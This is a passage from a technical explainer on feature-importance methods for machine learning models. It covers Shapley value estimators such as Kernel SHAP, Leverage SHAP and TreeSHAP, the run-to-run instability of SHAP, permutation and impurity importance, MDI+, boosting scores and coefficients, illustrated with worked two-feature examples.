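1. Put the features in a random order, draw a random background row, and run the model on that row.
2. Replace the row's values with the case's values, one feature at a time in the chosen order, and run the model after each replacement.
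3. Credit each change in the output to the feature just replaced.
4. Repeat with new orders and new rows, then average each feature's credits.

Each pass runs the model n + 1 times and gives every feature one credit. The standard error of an attribution is the standard deviation of the feature's credits divided by the square root of the number of passes, so halving the error takes four times as many passes.

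In the two-feature example, when the input is (1, 1), a pass gives x1 zero credit half the time, because the background row already has x1 = 1. Of the remaining passes, three-quarters give it 0.7 and the rest give it 0.5. The mean is 0.325, the exact Shapley value, and the standard deviation is 0.33. The standard error is 0.033 after 100 passes, about a tenth of the attribution, and 0.0033 after 10,000.

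Most of this noise comes from the background rows rather than the orders. If the analyst averages over all four background rows in every pass, the credit of x1 in each pass can only be 0.30 or 0.35, and the standard error after 100 passes falls from 0.033 to 0.0025. This requires four times as many model runs.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the estimation into a regression. Suppose we try to predict the value of every coalition by adding up one number for each member. If the features interact, no set of numbers fits perfectly. But under one particular weighting of the coalitions, the numbers that fit best are exactly the Shapley values, a fact that Abraham Charnes and colleagues published in 1988. The regression is:

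minimise Σ w(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

The inner sum covers the features in S, and the outer sum covers every coalition except the empty one and the full one. Those two enter through a constraint instead: all the attributions φᵢ together must add up to the full coalition's value minus the empty coalition's value. The weight of a coalition of size s is:

w(s) = 1 / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

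Here C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. With ten features, a coalition of one feature gets 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

In the two-feature example, the sum has only two coalitions, and they have equal weights. Without the constraint, the best fit would give each feature its value alone, 0.30 and 0.10. The constraint requires a total of 0.45, and splitting the missing 0.05 equally keeps the error smallest, which gives the Shapley values 0.325 and 0.125.

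When there are many features, Kernel SHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and solves the regression on that sample. For each sampled coalition, it averages the model's predictions over the background rows. Each coalition helps determine all the attributions, so Kernel SHAP usually needs fewer model runs than order sampling to reach the same accuracy.

The constraint makes the attributions add up correctly in every run, however few coalitions the analyst samples, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual attributions are accurate.

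Two refinements help a lot. The first is to avoid drawing the same coalition twice. The second, paired sampling, is to follow every sampled coalition with its complement, which contains all the other features. In Musco and Witter's experiments (*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2024), pairing cut the squared error of their own regression method by a factor of about four or more.

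*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing each sampled coalition with its complement works so well. Any value function is the sum of an "even" part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an "odd" part, which has the same size but opposite signs for the two. The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. Whatever a feature adds to the even part by joining one coalition, it subtracts by joining the coalition of all the other features missing from the first, and Shapley's formula weights the two contributions equally. Shapley values therefore depend only on the differences in value between coalitions and their complements, which pairing lets the regression separate from the even part.

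In the two-feature example, the attribution of x1 is half the difference between the values of the full and empty coalitions (0.90 − 0.45) plus half the difference between the values of x1 alone and x2 alone (0.75 − 0.55). This gives 0.225 + 0.10 = 0.325.

### Newer estimators

Musco and Witter replaced Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities, which are a reasonable guess, with probabilities based on leverage scores, a standard statistical measure of how much each row of a regression matters to the fit. In this regression, a coalition of s of the n features has a leverage score of 1/C(n, s). Sampling in proportion to these scores means picking a size between 1 and n − 1, with every size equally likely, and then picking a random coalition of that size. Kernel SHAP draws very small and very large coalitions more often than this.

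Leverage SHAP provably fits the regression almost as well as the true Shapley values do, using a number of model evaluations roughly proportional to n log n for n features. The guarantee for the attributions themselves is weaker when features interact strongly, because a sum of one number per feature then fits the coalition values badly. Musco and Witter note that later work proved guarantees for Kernel SHAP as well.

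Tests of Leverage SHAP on eight datasets used boosted trees, for which the true Shapley values can be computed exactly. On average, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP. On data about crime in US communities, with ten evaluations per feature, the mean squared error relative to the size of the true attributions was 0.118 for basic Kernel SHAP, 0.023 for the library's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Most of the improvement over basic Kernel SHAP on this dataset therefore came from the library's refinements, including pairing.

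Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replaced the linear regression with a more flexible model. Their best method, Tree MSR, fits boosted trees that predict a coalition's value from its members. It computes the exact Shapley values of those trees, then uses sampled coalitions to correct for the trees' prediction errors. Because Shapley values are additive, the corrected values are right on average, and a better fit leaves less for the noisy sampling step to estimate. To keep the correction unbiased, the method measures each set of trees' errors on coalitions it didn't use to fit them.

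With 40 evaluations per feature, Tree MSR's squared error was on average 11 times lower than that of order sampling, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With far fewer evaluations it did worse than Kernel SHAP, because the trees had too few coalitions to learn from. The test probably favored Tree MSR on datasets with 30 or more features, because the model to explain was a random forest, which boosted trees should be good at imitating. The largest gain over Leverage SHAP, nearly 300-fold, was on one of those datasets. But Tree MSR also had about 30 times less error than Leverage SHAP on census data, where the model was a neural network.

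Fumagalli and colleagues used their result about odd and even parts to build another estimator, OddSHAP. It uses boosted trees to find the most important interactions in the odd part of the value function, then fits a regression to those interactions alone. They compared eleven estimators on eight problems, with about 100 evaluations per feature. OddSHAP had the lowest error on the four largest problems, which had 60 to 101 features, and the second lowest on the other four. The table shows how many times smaller each method's squared error was than that of order sampling on four of the problems:

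| Estimator | Real estate, 15 features | Cancer, 30 features | Health survey, 79 features | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP | 16 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo | 410 | 0.4 | 15 | 4.8 |
| OddSHAP | 10,000 | 26 | 60 | 21 |

These are ratios of squared errors, so a 60-fold gain makes the typical error in an attribution about eight times smaller. The gains vary greatly between problems, and on the cancer data the regression-adjusted method did worse than plain order sampling.

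### TreeSHAP and its two forms

Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Lee published TreeSHAP, a fast, exact method for trees, in 2018. An ensemble's attributions are the sum or average of its trees' attributions, so the method can handle each tree separately. Its two forms compute different quantities.

The interventional form computes marginal values by comparing the case with one background row at a time, leaf by leaf. Suppose reaching a leaf requires the case's values for *a* features and the background row's values for *b* features. Each of the *a* features then gets the leaf's output times (*a* − 1)! *b*!/(*a* + *b*)!, and each of the *b* features loses the leaf's output times *a*! (*b* − 1)!/(*a* + *b*)!. Adding these up over the leaves gives the exact Shapley values for that background row, and averaging over the rows gives the marginal values. The work grows with the number of leaves and background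 rows, not the number of coalitions.

For the input (1, 1) and the background row (0, 0), the leaf for (1, 1) outputs 0.9 and is reached only when both features come from the input, so each feature gets 0.45. The leaf for (1, 0) outputs 0.6 and is reached only when x1 comes from the input and x2 from the background row, so x1 gains 0.3 and x2 loses 0.3. Together, the other two leaves subtract 0.15 from x1 and add 0.05 to x2. The totals are 0.6 for x1 and 0.2 for x2.

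The path-dependent form uses no background data. To value a coalition, it walks down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it takes the branch the case would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighted by the share of training rows that went each way.

This average can differ from the conditional expectation, although Lundberg and colleagues presented the two as the same. Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample with six training rows, in which the (x1, x2) values (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur twice each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) once each. The tree splits on x1 first and x2 second. If only x2 = 0 is known, two of the three matching rows have x1 = 0, so the correct weights for the x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 branches are 2/3 and 1/3. The path-dependent walk gives each branch a weight of 1/2, because the first split sends half of all the training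 rows each way. A quick fix is unlikely because exact conditional expectations are hard to compute even for trees.

The same walk can also give a result that differs from the marginal value. If only x1 = 0 is known, the walk weights the two values of x2 by 2/3 and 1/3 instead of the marginal 1/2 and 1/2. The path-dependent form therefore uses x1 as information about x2, but not the reverse, only because the tree splits on x1 first.

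To see how this affects the attributions, keep these six rows and let the tree output the probabilities of the two-feature classifier. A second tree that splits on x2 first can make exactly the same predictions. For the input (1, 1), the attributions are:

| Method | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, either tree | 0.317 | 0.117 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.283 | 0.150 |
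| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x1 first | 0.342 | 0.092 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on x2 first | 0.258 | 0.175 |

The two trees give the same output for every input, but the path-dependent form gives x1 nearly four times as much credit as x2 for one tree and only one and a half times as much for the other. Its values also don't lie between the marginal and conditional ones. In a large ensemble, split orders vary from tree to tree, which may even out some of the difference but isn't guaranteed to.

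The SHAP library's tree explainer uses the interventional form if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent form if not. For other models, the library's general-purpose explainer evaluates every coalition when there are ten features or fewer and samples feature orders when there are more. The analyst can also choose Kernel SHAP.

### Estimating conditional values

For conditional values, the analyst also has to estimate how the features vary together. One approach is to estimate the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones and sample from it. The estimate can come from training rows with known features similar to those of the case being explained, from an assumed family of distributions such as the multivariate normal, or from a generative model such as a neural network trained to produce realistic rows.

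The other approach estimates the conditional expectation directly, without first estimating the distribution. It regresses the model's outputs on the known features, which works because the conditional expectation is the prediction that minimizes expected squared error. The analyst can fit a separate regression for each coalition or a single regression for all of them, with a special value marking the unknown features.

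The true conditional Shapley values are unknown for real data, but researchers can compute them for data simulated from a known distribution. If they also keep the number of features small enough to go through every coalition, all the error comes from the estimated expectations. Experiments of this kind started with a simple, interpretable model and moved on to more complex ones, varying the strength of dependence between features and the number of training rows.

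Methods that assumed a family of distributions were generally the most accurate when the assumption was right or nearly right. When the distribution was unknown, as it is for most real data, generative models and regressions similar in form to the model being explained were better choices.

In practice, the choice may depend on speed. The regressions are often slow to train but then produce explanations quickly, while the sampling methods are often quick to set up but slow to produce each explanation. A bank that explains thousands of decisions a day might therefore prefer the regressions, while a researcher with a handful of cases might prefer sampling.

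### Running the same explanation twice

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP results change when an analyst only repeats the computation. In one experiment, they trained an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, to predict which borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset would fall seriously behind on their debts. They then ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same trained network and the same 9,000 test cases, changing only the random seed for choosing 100 background rows from the training data. The dataset has ten features, so the limit of 1,024 coalitions was high enough to include every coalition without sampling.

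Five runs make ten pairs of runs for each case, or 90,000 comparisons in all. When the researchers drew the background rows at random, the leading feature differed between the two runs in 42.9% of the comparisons. The share was 32.0% when they used "compress then explain", a method that picks rows that together resemble the full training data. With either method, the leading feature varied across the five runs for about two thirds of the borrowers.

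This was an extreme case. For the same type of network on two smaller datasets, about diabetes and German loans, the leading feature differed in only 4% to 7% of comparisons. On those datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On medical data with 278 features, where each explanation was limited to ten features, the leading feature differed in 34% to 38% of comparisons.

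The attributions themselves changed very little, even on the credit data. A ranking can change completely when several features have nearly equal attributions, and Hwang and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that this happened here. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in the data fell behind on payments, and many of the average attributions were small. Reporting the leading feature's attribution together with those of features with similar values would give readers a fairer idea of how certain the order is.

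Using more background rows makes the results more consistent between runs. On the credit data, the set of three leading features differed between runs in 49% of comparisons with 100 random rows and in 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, the differences practically vanished with all 313 training rows. They persisted on the German loan data, which has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, of which each run covered only 1,024. Even with all 790 training rows as background, the three leading features of the neural networks differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons for most ways of choosing the rows. Estimators such as OddSHAP could reduce the noise from covering only some of the coalitions, but not the noise from a small background sample, because they take the coalition values as given.

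The network gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, and the noise changed the explanation of that prediction from run to run. Over five runs, credit history ranked from third to eleventh, and no feature was among the top three in more than three runs.

Another common practice is to summarise the training data with 100 cluster centres, found by the K-means algorithm. Repeated runs then give similar results, but those results can be wrong. Hwang and colleagues tested this with a decision tree on the credit data, comparing the results with those from the full training background. The three leading features differed substantially in 89% of comparisons when the background was cluster centres, against 6% when it was random rows. The centres combine values from different people and leave out unusual ones, which changes the average borrower used for comparison.

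Conditional values also varied between runs. On the diabetes data, the leading feature differed in 5% to 6% of comparisons for conditional values and in 7% to 9% for marginal ones. The two methods had different settings, so the gap is weak evidence about which kind of value is more stable.

Averaging over many cases doesn't fully remove this noise from a global ranking, because mean absolute SHAP ignores signs. Suppose a feature's true attribution is zero in every case, but the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.033, the standard error for x1 after 100 passes. The positive and negative errors cancel in an ordinary average, but their absolute values average about 0.026, however many cases are included. That is a quarter of x2's true score in the two-feature example.

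## How permutation and built-in importances are computed

Permutation importance needs far fewer model runs than Shapley values. Shuffling each of 20 features ten times takes 201 runs over the test set, including one on the intact data, and gives a score for every feature. Built-in importance needs no extra runs because it uses quantities that training already produced.

### The original version, for random forests

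Breiman, in *Random Forests* (2001), introduced permutation importance by exploiting a quirk of how forests train. Each tree's random resample misses about a third of the training rows, and these "out-of-bag" rows can serve as a test set for that tree. To score one feature:

1. For each tree, shuffle the feature's values among the tree's out-of-bag rows.
2. Run those rows down the tree and record its votes.
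3. After the last tree, take the majority vote for each row and compute the error rate.
4. Report the percentage by which this error rate exceeds the one for intact data.

Breiman tried permutation importance on a random forest that predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error rate. A forest trained on that issue alone had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

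*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) describes a slightly different version, which averages the drop in each tree's out-of-bag accuracy over all the trees. A tree that never splits on the feature contributes zero. In both versions, the analyst shuffles the inputs of one tree at a time, so the method only works for ensembles of this kind.

### Permutation importance for any model

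Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffled the input to the whole model instead, which works for any model. With K repeated shuffles, the importance of feature j is:

Iⱼ = (average loss over K shuffles of feature j) − (loss on the intact rows)

The loss can be any measure of error. For a score like accuracy, where higher is better, the two terms swap places.

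In the two-feature example, the classifier's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.80. Shuffling x1 makes the predicted label independent of the true one, and accuracy falls to 0.50, so the importance of x1 is 0.30. Shuffling x2 never changes the predicted label, so the importance of x2 is 0.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0/1 label, starts at 0.145. Shuffling x1 gives half the rows the wrong value, which moves their predictions by 0.5 if x2 is 0 and by 0.7 if x2 is 1. Because the original predictions are the true probabilities, moving one by d raises its expected squared error by d². The expected score therefore rises by half the average of 0.25 and 0.49, or 0.185. Shuffling x2 moves the predictions for half the rows by 0.1 or 0.3, which raises the expected score by 0.025.

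| Score | Intact | x1 shuffled | x2 shuffled | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Accuracy, threshold 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.330 | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.025 |
| Log loss | 0.456 | 0.932 | 0.533 | 0.476 | 0.077 |

x1 comes first every time, but x2 is worth anything from nothing to over 40% as much. scikit-learn's guide warns that the choice of score can be critical when one class is rare. If only 2% of cases have label 1 and the model never gives any of them a probability above 0.5, shuffling will often leave accuracy at 98%, and every feature will look useless.

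Permutation scores don't have to sum to any particular total. Shuffling x1 and x2 together raises the Brier score by 0.205, but their separate scores sum to 0.21. Molnar's textbook explains that shuffling either feature destroys the interaction between them, so the sum counts the interaction twice.

Fisher and colleagues preferred to divide the two losses rather than subtract them. With the Brier score, the ratio is 2.28 for x1 and 1.17 for x2, where 1 means no reliance on the feature. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl note in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018) that ratios may be easier to compare between models but become unstable when the original error is close to zero. For a single model and a single score, ratios and differences rank the features in the same order.

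### Repeats, and which rows to use

Permutation importance computed from a single shuffle varies with the random order drawn. Fisher and colleagues removed this randomness by pairing every row with the feature value of every other row, which takes n(n − 1) predictions for n rows. Splitting the rows into two halves and swapping the feature's values between them requires fewer predictions. Most software shuffles several times and averages the results.

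Repeating the shuffle reduces only some of the random variation in a permutation importance. Suppose the test set for the two-feature classifier has 200 rows. With a single shuffle, the randomness of the shuffling gives x1's Brier importance a standard deviation of about 0.021, and averaging ten shuffles cuts this to 0.007. The random selection of the 200 test cases contributes another 0.017, which more shuffles don't reduce. A small spread between repeats can therefore make a score look more certain than it is.

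Chance in training also affects importance scores. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the learning algorithm. Measuring the latter requires refitting the model on resampled data. Their R package warns users who request a confidence interval from fewer than ten resamples.

Permutation importance shows how much a model uses a feature when it is computed on training rows, and how much the feature helps the model predict new cases when it is computed on held-out rows. Suppose a model has memorised its training cases by patient number. Shuffling the patient number ruins its predictions on the training rows but makes no difference on new patients. scikit-learn's guide suggests that features with this pattern may be causing the model to overfit. Fisher and colleagues proved that training rows can give a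 good estimate of held-out importance if the class of models is simple enough for the amount of data, but this result is of little use for a large boosted ensemble.

### When features share information

Shuffling one feature at a time, like computing marginal Shapley values, relies on predictions for unrealistic combinations of values. It can also hide a feature's usefulness, because the model may get the same information from another feature. In *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018) describe a random forest that classified about 95% of breast tumours correctly using 30 measurements of each, yet shuffling any one measurement barely changed its accuracy.

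One remedy is to shuffle related features together, keeping each row's values for them intact as a set. Parr and colleagues did this with latitude and longitude in data on New York apartments and found that the pair was very important. The analyst has to choose the groups, and a bigger group tends to get a bigger score.

Conditional permutation importance, on the other hand, replaces a feature's value with one that is plausible given the other features. The score then measures only what the feature adds to them. There are several ways to find plausible values:

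- Shuffle within subgroups. Molnar's textbook scores a model that predicts the sex of penguins by shuffling body mass within each species, so that a light species never gets a heavy one's mass. Even then, a light penguin can end up with the flippers of a heavy one from the same species.
- Shuffle within cells of a grid. For each tree in a forest, Strobl and colleagues take the cutpoints at which the tree splits the correlated features, extend them across the whole dataset, and shuffle only among rows in the same cell.
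- Shuffle the residuals. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes a method that predicts the feature from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors between rows, and adds them back. If height predicts a weight of 88 kg and the row receives someone else's error of −6 kg, the new weight is 82 kg.
- Draw from a fitted distribution, as for conditional Shapley values. The options that Burk and colleagues offer include a forest-based method that handles categories as well as continuous features.

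Strobl and colleagues applied their grid to 310 short protein sequences to predict whether each would bind to a target. The polarity of the third position rose from eleventh place to seventh, passing two features whose ordinary scores came partly from their correlation with influential features.

An analyst can also condition on only some of the other features. This falls between ordinary permutation importance, which conditions on none of them, and fully conditional permutation importance, which conditions on all of them.

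### Dropping a feature and refitting

The most direct way to measure the effect of removing a feature is to delete its column, retrain the model and compare the losses. This method has several names, including drop-column importance and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). It requires one training run per feature, or several if training is random. On the apartment data, Parr and colleagues needed about 20 seconds for refitting and one second for shuffling.

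They call the result a "ground truth" for feature importance, which is too strong. When they duplicated the longitude column, previously the most important feature, both copies scored zero because the forest could use one when the other was removed. Fisher and colleagues call this measure "algorithm reliance" because it compares two different models and so doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature.

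The two-feature example shows how far the variants can diverge. As before, add a column x3 that copies x1 and that the original classifier ignores. Measured by the Brier score, with the best possible model after each refit, the importances are:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 and x3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 0.185 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Conditional shuffling | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.185 |
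| Dropping and refitting | 0 | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.0925 |

With conditional shuffling, x1 scores zero because x3 determines its value, so shuffling leaves x1 unchanged. As a result, x2 ranks first, although the classifier depends far more on x1.

The refitting scores are half as large for a different reason. After a shuffle, the original model makes its usual prediction from a wrong value, while a model refitted without the feature predicts the average over that feature's values. If the features are independent and both models predict the true probabilities, shuffling increases the squared error exactly twice as much as refitting does.

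Milder versions of this occur in real data. Breiman found that feature 8 in a diabetes dataset had the second-highest permutation importance, behind feature 2. But adding feature 8 to a forest that used only feature 2 reduced the error rate from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two features carry some of the same information. Adding feature 6 instead, which ranked third, reduced it to 26.4%. Ewald and colleagues used both shuffling and refitting to score the features in a forest that predicts daily bike rentals. Four features made the top six with both methods, but in a different order.

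### Impurity importance

A decision tree chooses splits that make the labels in each branch more uniform. The usual measure of mixing is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of rows with label 1. It is the chance that two rows drawn at random from the node (with replacement) have different labels. The impurity importance of a feature in one tree is:

Σ (share of training rows reaching the split) × (impurity before − average impurity after)

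The sum covers every split on that feature, and the average weights each branch by its number of rows.

Suppose a tree for the two-feature example splits on x1 first. At the root, p is 0.45 and the impurity is 0.495. The split produces branches with p = 0.15 and p = 0.75, whose impurities are 0.255 and 0.375. Their average is 0.315, so x1's importance is 0.18. Each branch then splits on x2, which reduces impurity by 0.005 in the first branch and 0.045 in the second. Each branch holds half the rows, so x2's importance is 0.025.

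A tree that splits on x2 first makes identical predictions but gives 0.185 to x1 and 0.02 to x2. A forest's score is the average over its trees, so it falls in between. The order of splits hardly changes the scores in this example, but when features are correlated, the one the tree splits on first can get most of the importance.

The calculation normally uses the same rows that trained the tree, and it favours features with many distinct values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues documented this bias in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007).

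### Impurity importance as a regression, and MDI+

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023) proved in *MDI+* that impurity importance (MDI, "mean decrease in impurity") measures how well a linear regression fits. They use the variance of the labels as the impurity. For 0/1 labels this is p(1 − p), half the Gini impurity, so the scores in the example become 0.09 and 0.0125.

The proof turns each split into a variable called a stump, which is positive for rows that go left, negative for rows that go right, and zero for rows that never reach the split. In the example the values are 1, −1 and 0. Regressing the label on the single x1 stump gives fitted values of 0.15 and 0.75, the average labels in the two branches. These account for 0.09 of the label's total variance of 0.2475, so the regression's R² is 0.09 / 0.2475 = 0.364. Impurity importance is the 0.09, not divided by the total variance, which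 is why Agarwal and colleagues call it an unnormalised R².

For x2, the regression has two stumps, one for each branch, and an R² of 0.051. The stumps are uncorrelated with each other on the training rows, so the features' R² values add up to the R² of the whole tree, 0.414.

Impurity importance has the same weakness as R² on training data, which rises with every variable added, useful or not. For a fixed tree and n training rows, each split adds the noise variance divided by n to its feature's expected score. With a noise variance of 0.145 and 1,000 rows, a useless feature with 50 splits has an expected score of about 0.007, more than half of x2's score. Real trees choose their splits to fit the training labels, which should make the inflation worse.

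MDI+ keeps the stumps but changes the regression:

- It adds the raw feature next to its stumps, because step functions are bad at fitting smooth trends.
- It replaces ordinary least squares with a regression that shrinks the coefficients, such as ridge regression or, for classes, penalised logistic regression.
- It predicts each row from coefficients estimated without that row.
- It lets the analyst replace R² with another measure, such as log loss.

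MDI+ scores a feature by setting all the variables derived from other features to their means, making predictions, and comparing them with the labels. The forest's score is again an average over trees.

The new regression is also a classifier, which Agarwal and colleagues call RF+. They report that it predicts about 5% better than the forest across a variety of real datasets, which supports using MDI+ to learn about the data. But the scores describe RF+, so anyone using them to explain the original forest's behaviour is explaining a slightly different model.

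### Gain, cover and split count

Boosted trees come with at least three built-in scores. Gain is how much a feature's splits reduce the training loss, and it plays the same role as impurity decrease. Cover is the number of training rows that reach those splits, although in XGBoost, a popular boosting library, rows with confident predictions count for less. Split count, which XGBoost calls "weight", is how often the trees split on the feature.

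A single tree is enough to make them disagree. Take the tree that splits on x1 and then splits each branch on x2. If it is the first tree in an unpenalised boosted ensemble that starts from the average prediction, its gains are proportional to the impurity decreases:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain, as impurity decrease | 0.18 | 0.025 |
| Average gain per split | 0.18 | 0.0125 |
| Total cover, as a share of rows | 1 | 1 |
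| Average cover per split | 1 | 0.5 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 |

x1 leads by gain, the two tie on total cover, and x2 leads by split count. Split count tends to reward continuous features that the trees cut many times for small improvements, and a yes-or-no feature can be used only once on any path down a tree. Even "gain" is ambiguous, since XGBoost uses the word for the average per split and LightGBM, another boosting library, for the total. A paper that reports "XGBoost feature importance" without saying which score it used has left out something that can change the ranking.

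### Coefficients

In a logistic regression, a feature's coefficient is the change in the log-odds when the feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the odds ratio. A logistic regression with no interaction term, fitted to unlimited data from the two-feature example, has coefficients of 3.11 for x1 and 1.37 for x2, or odds ratios of about 22 and 4. It predicts 0.07, 0.23, 0.63 and 0.87 where the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, because it uses the same coefficient for x2 whatever the value of x1, while x2 actually matters more when x1 is 1.

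The coefficients here are comparable because both features are 0 or 1 equally often, but coefficients usually aren't comparable. For example, a coefficient of 0.05 for age in years becomes 0.5 for age in decades, though the predictions stay the same. The standard fix is to multiply each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, or equivalently to standardise the inputs before fitting. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the standardised coefficient for age is 0.75. A condition that affects one patient in ten might have a larger coefficient, 0.8, but its standard deviation is 0.3, so its standardised coefficient is only 0.24. For a patient who has the condition, 0.8 is still the relevant number.

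If the regression penalises large coefficients, as the lasso and ridge do, features must be standardised before fitting. Otherwise the penalty falls hardest on features with small numerical ranges, which need larger coefficients to have the same effect, so the choice of units changes the model itself. Standardising doesn't help with correlated features, though. If two columns are identical, an unpenalised regression can divide the weight between them in any way without changing its predictions.

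### A model with no built-in score

A support vector machine with a linear kernel has one coefficient per feature, like a logistic regression. With the widely used radial kernel, the score for a new case x is:

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Here xᵢ is a stored training row, yᵢ is its label written as +1 or −1, αᵢ is its weight, and b and γ are constants. Each weight belongs to a row, and the features enter only through the distance between rows, so the fitted model has no weight for an individual feature such as age or blood pressure.

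Any feature ranking for such a model has to come from its outputs. Molnar's textbook computes permutation importance for a support vector machine that predicts daily bike rentals, using mean absolute error as the loss. The most important feature is the number of rentals two days earlier, and the least important is whether the day is a holiday.

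## When the three measures must agree and when they must differ

Where a model has all three kinds of score, algebra sometimes settles in advance whether they will rank the features alike. The easiest case is an additive model, which sums one term per feature:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

If the features are independent, learning the value of feature j changes the expected prediction by gⱼ(xⱼ) minus its mean, regardless of which other features are already known. The contribution of feature j is therefore the same in every arrival order, and its Shapley value equals that contribution. Its mean absolute SHAP value is the average distance of gⱼ(xⱼ) from its mean.

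For permutation importance, take squared loss, which for predicted probabilities is the Brier score. It expands to y² − 2yf + f². Shuffling an independent feature leaves the overall distribution of predictions as it was, so the average of f² stays the same. Only the product yf changes, because the shuffled predictions no longer line up as well with the labels. The loss therefore rises by

Iⱼ = 2 Cov(y, gⱼ)

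If f(x) is the true probability of label 1, this equals 2 Var(gⱼ).

Impurity importance gives the same result. A tree cuts the data into boxes, and features that are independent overall stay independent inside each box, so a split on feature j can reduce only the variation that comes from gⱼ. A tree that keeps splitting until every term is constant in every leaf removes all of that variation. Because Gini impurity is twice the variance of a 0/1 label, the importance of feature j is then 2 Var(gⱼ). Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that the importances from Breiman's random forests estimate Var(gⱼ) for numeric outcomes, though the proof doesn't carry over easily to classification.

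Take a classifier that predicts 0.05 + 0.5x1 + 0.4x2, where both features are fair coins and the predictions are the true probabilities:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Permutation importance, Brier score | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Impurity importance, either split order | 0.125 | 0.08 |

The last two rows are identical, as the formulas require.

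In a linear model, gⱼ is a coefficient bⱼ times the feature. If the inputs are standardised and their distributions have the same shape, mean absolute SHAP is |bⱼ| times a constant, permutation importance is 2bⱼ², and the built-in score is |bⱼ|, so all three must rank the features by |bⱼ|.

Logistic regression behaves much the same way if the analyst uses log-odds for the attributions and log loss for the shuffling. With f as the log-odds, log loss is log(1 + eᶠ) − yf. Shuffling an independent feature again changes only the average of yf, so the permutation importance is Cov(y, gⱼ). For a well-specified model with independent, standardised, normally distributed features, this covariance is bⱼ² times a constant shared by all features.

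Mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance can rank features differently when the features' distributions differ in shape. Suppose one genetic marker raises a patient's risk by 0.5 but is carried by only one patient in a hundred, while a second marker raises risk by 0.04 and is carried by half of patients. The model is additive and correct, and the two markers are independent. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.0099 for the rare marker and 0.02 for the common one. Permutation importance, measured as the increase in squared error, is 0.0050 for the rare marker and 0.0008 for the common one. The common marker therefore scores about twice as high on SHAP, but the rare marker scores about six times as high on permutation importance, because squaring gives more weight to large, rare effects.

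### Perfect agreement about noise

When the three rankings must agree, computing the second and third adds no evidence. For example, suppose an analyst fits an ordinary least-squares regression to labels generated by coin tosses, using standardised features whose distributions have the same shape. The fitted coefficients are due to chance, but the three rankings still agree.

For any additive model, the permutation importance is

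Iⱼ = 2 Var(gⱼ) + 2 Cov(y − f, gⱼ)

Least squares makes the errors, y − f, uncorrelated with every feature on the training rows, so the last term is zero there and permutation importance is again 2bⱼ². The coefficients, mean absolute SHAP values and permutation importances all rank the features identically, even though no feature carries any information about the label.

The three measures no longer agree on held-out rows. If the features are independent, permutation importance on new rows is 2 Cov(y, gⱼ), which is zero for coin-toss labels, apart from sampling error. The coefficients don't change, and mean absolute SHAP hardly changes. So of the three scores, only held-out permutation importance could have shown that this model had fit noise.

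### What each score does with a contribution

In a model with interactions, a feature's contribution depends on which other features the model already has. The three measures differ in which of these contributions they use and how they use them.

The argument about yf still works without additivity if the features are independent and the loss is the Brier score. Permutation importance is then twice the covariance between the label and the feature's contribution when it joins last. In the running two-feature classifier, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, x1 contributes −0.25, −0.35, 0.25 and 0.35 when it joins after x2. Their covariance with the label is 0.0925, and twice that is 0.185, the permutation importance from the previous section.

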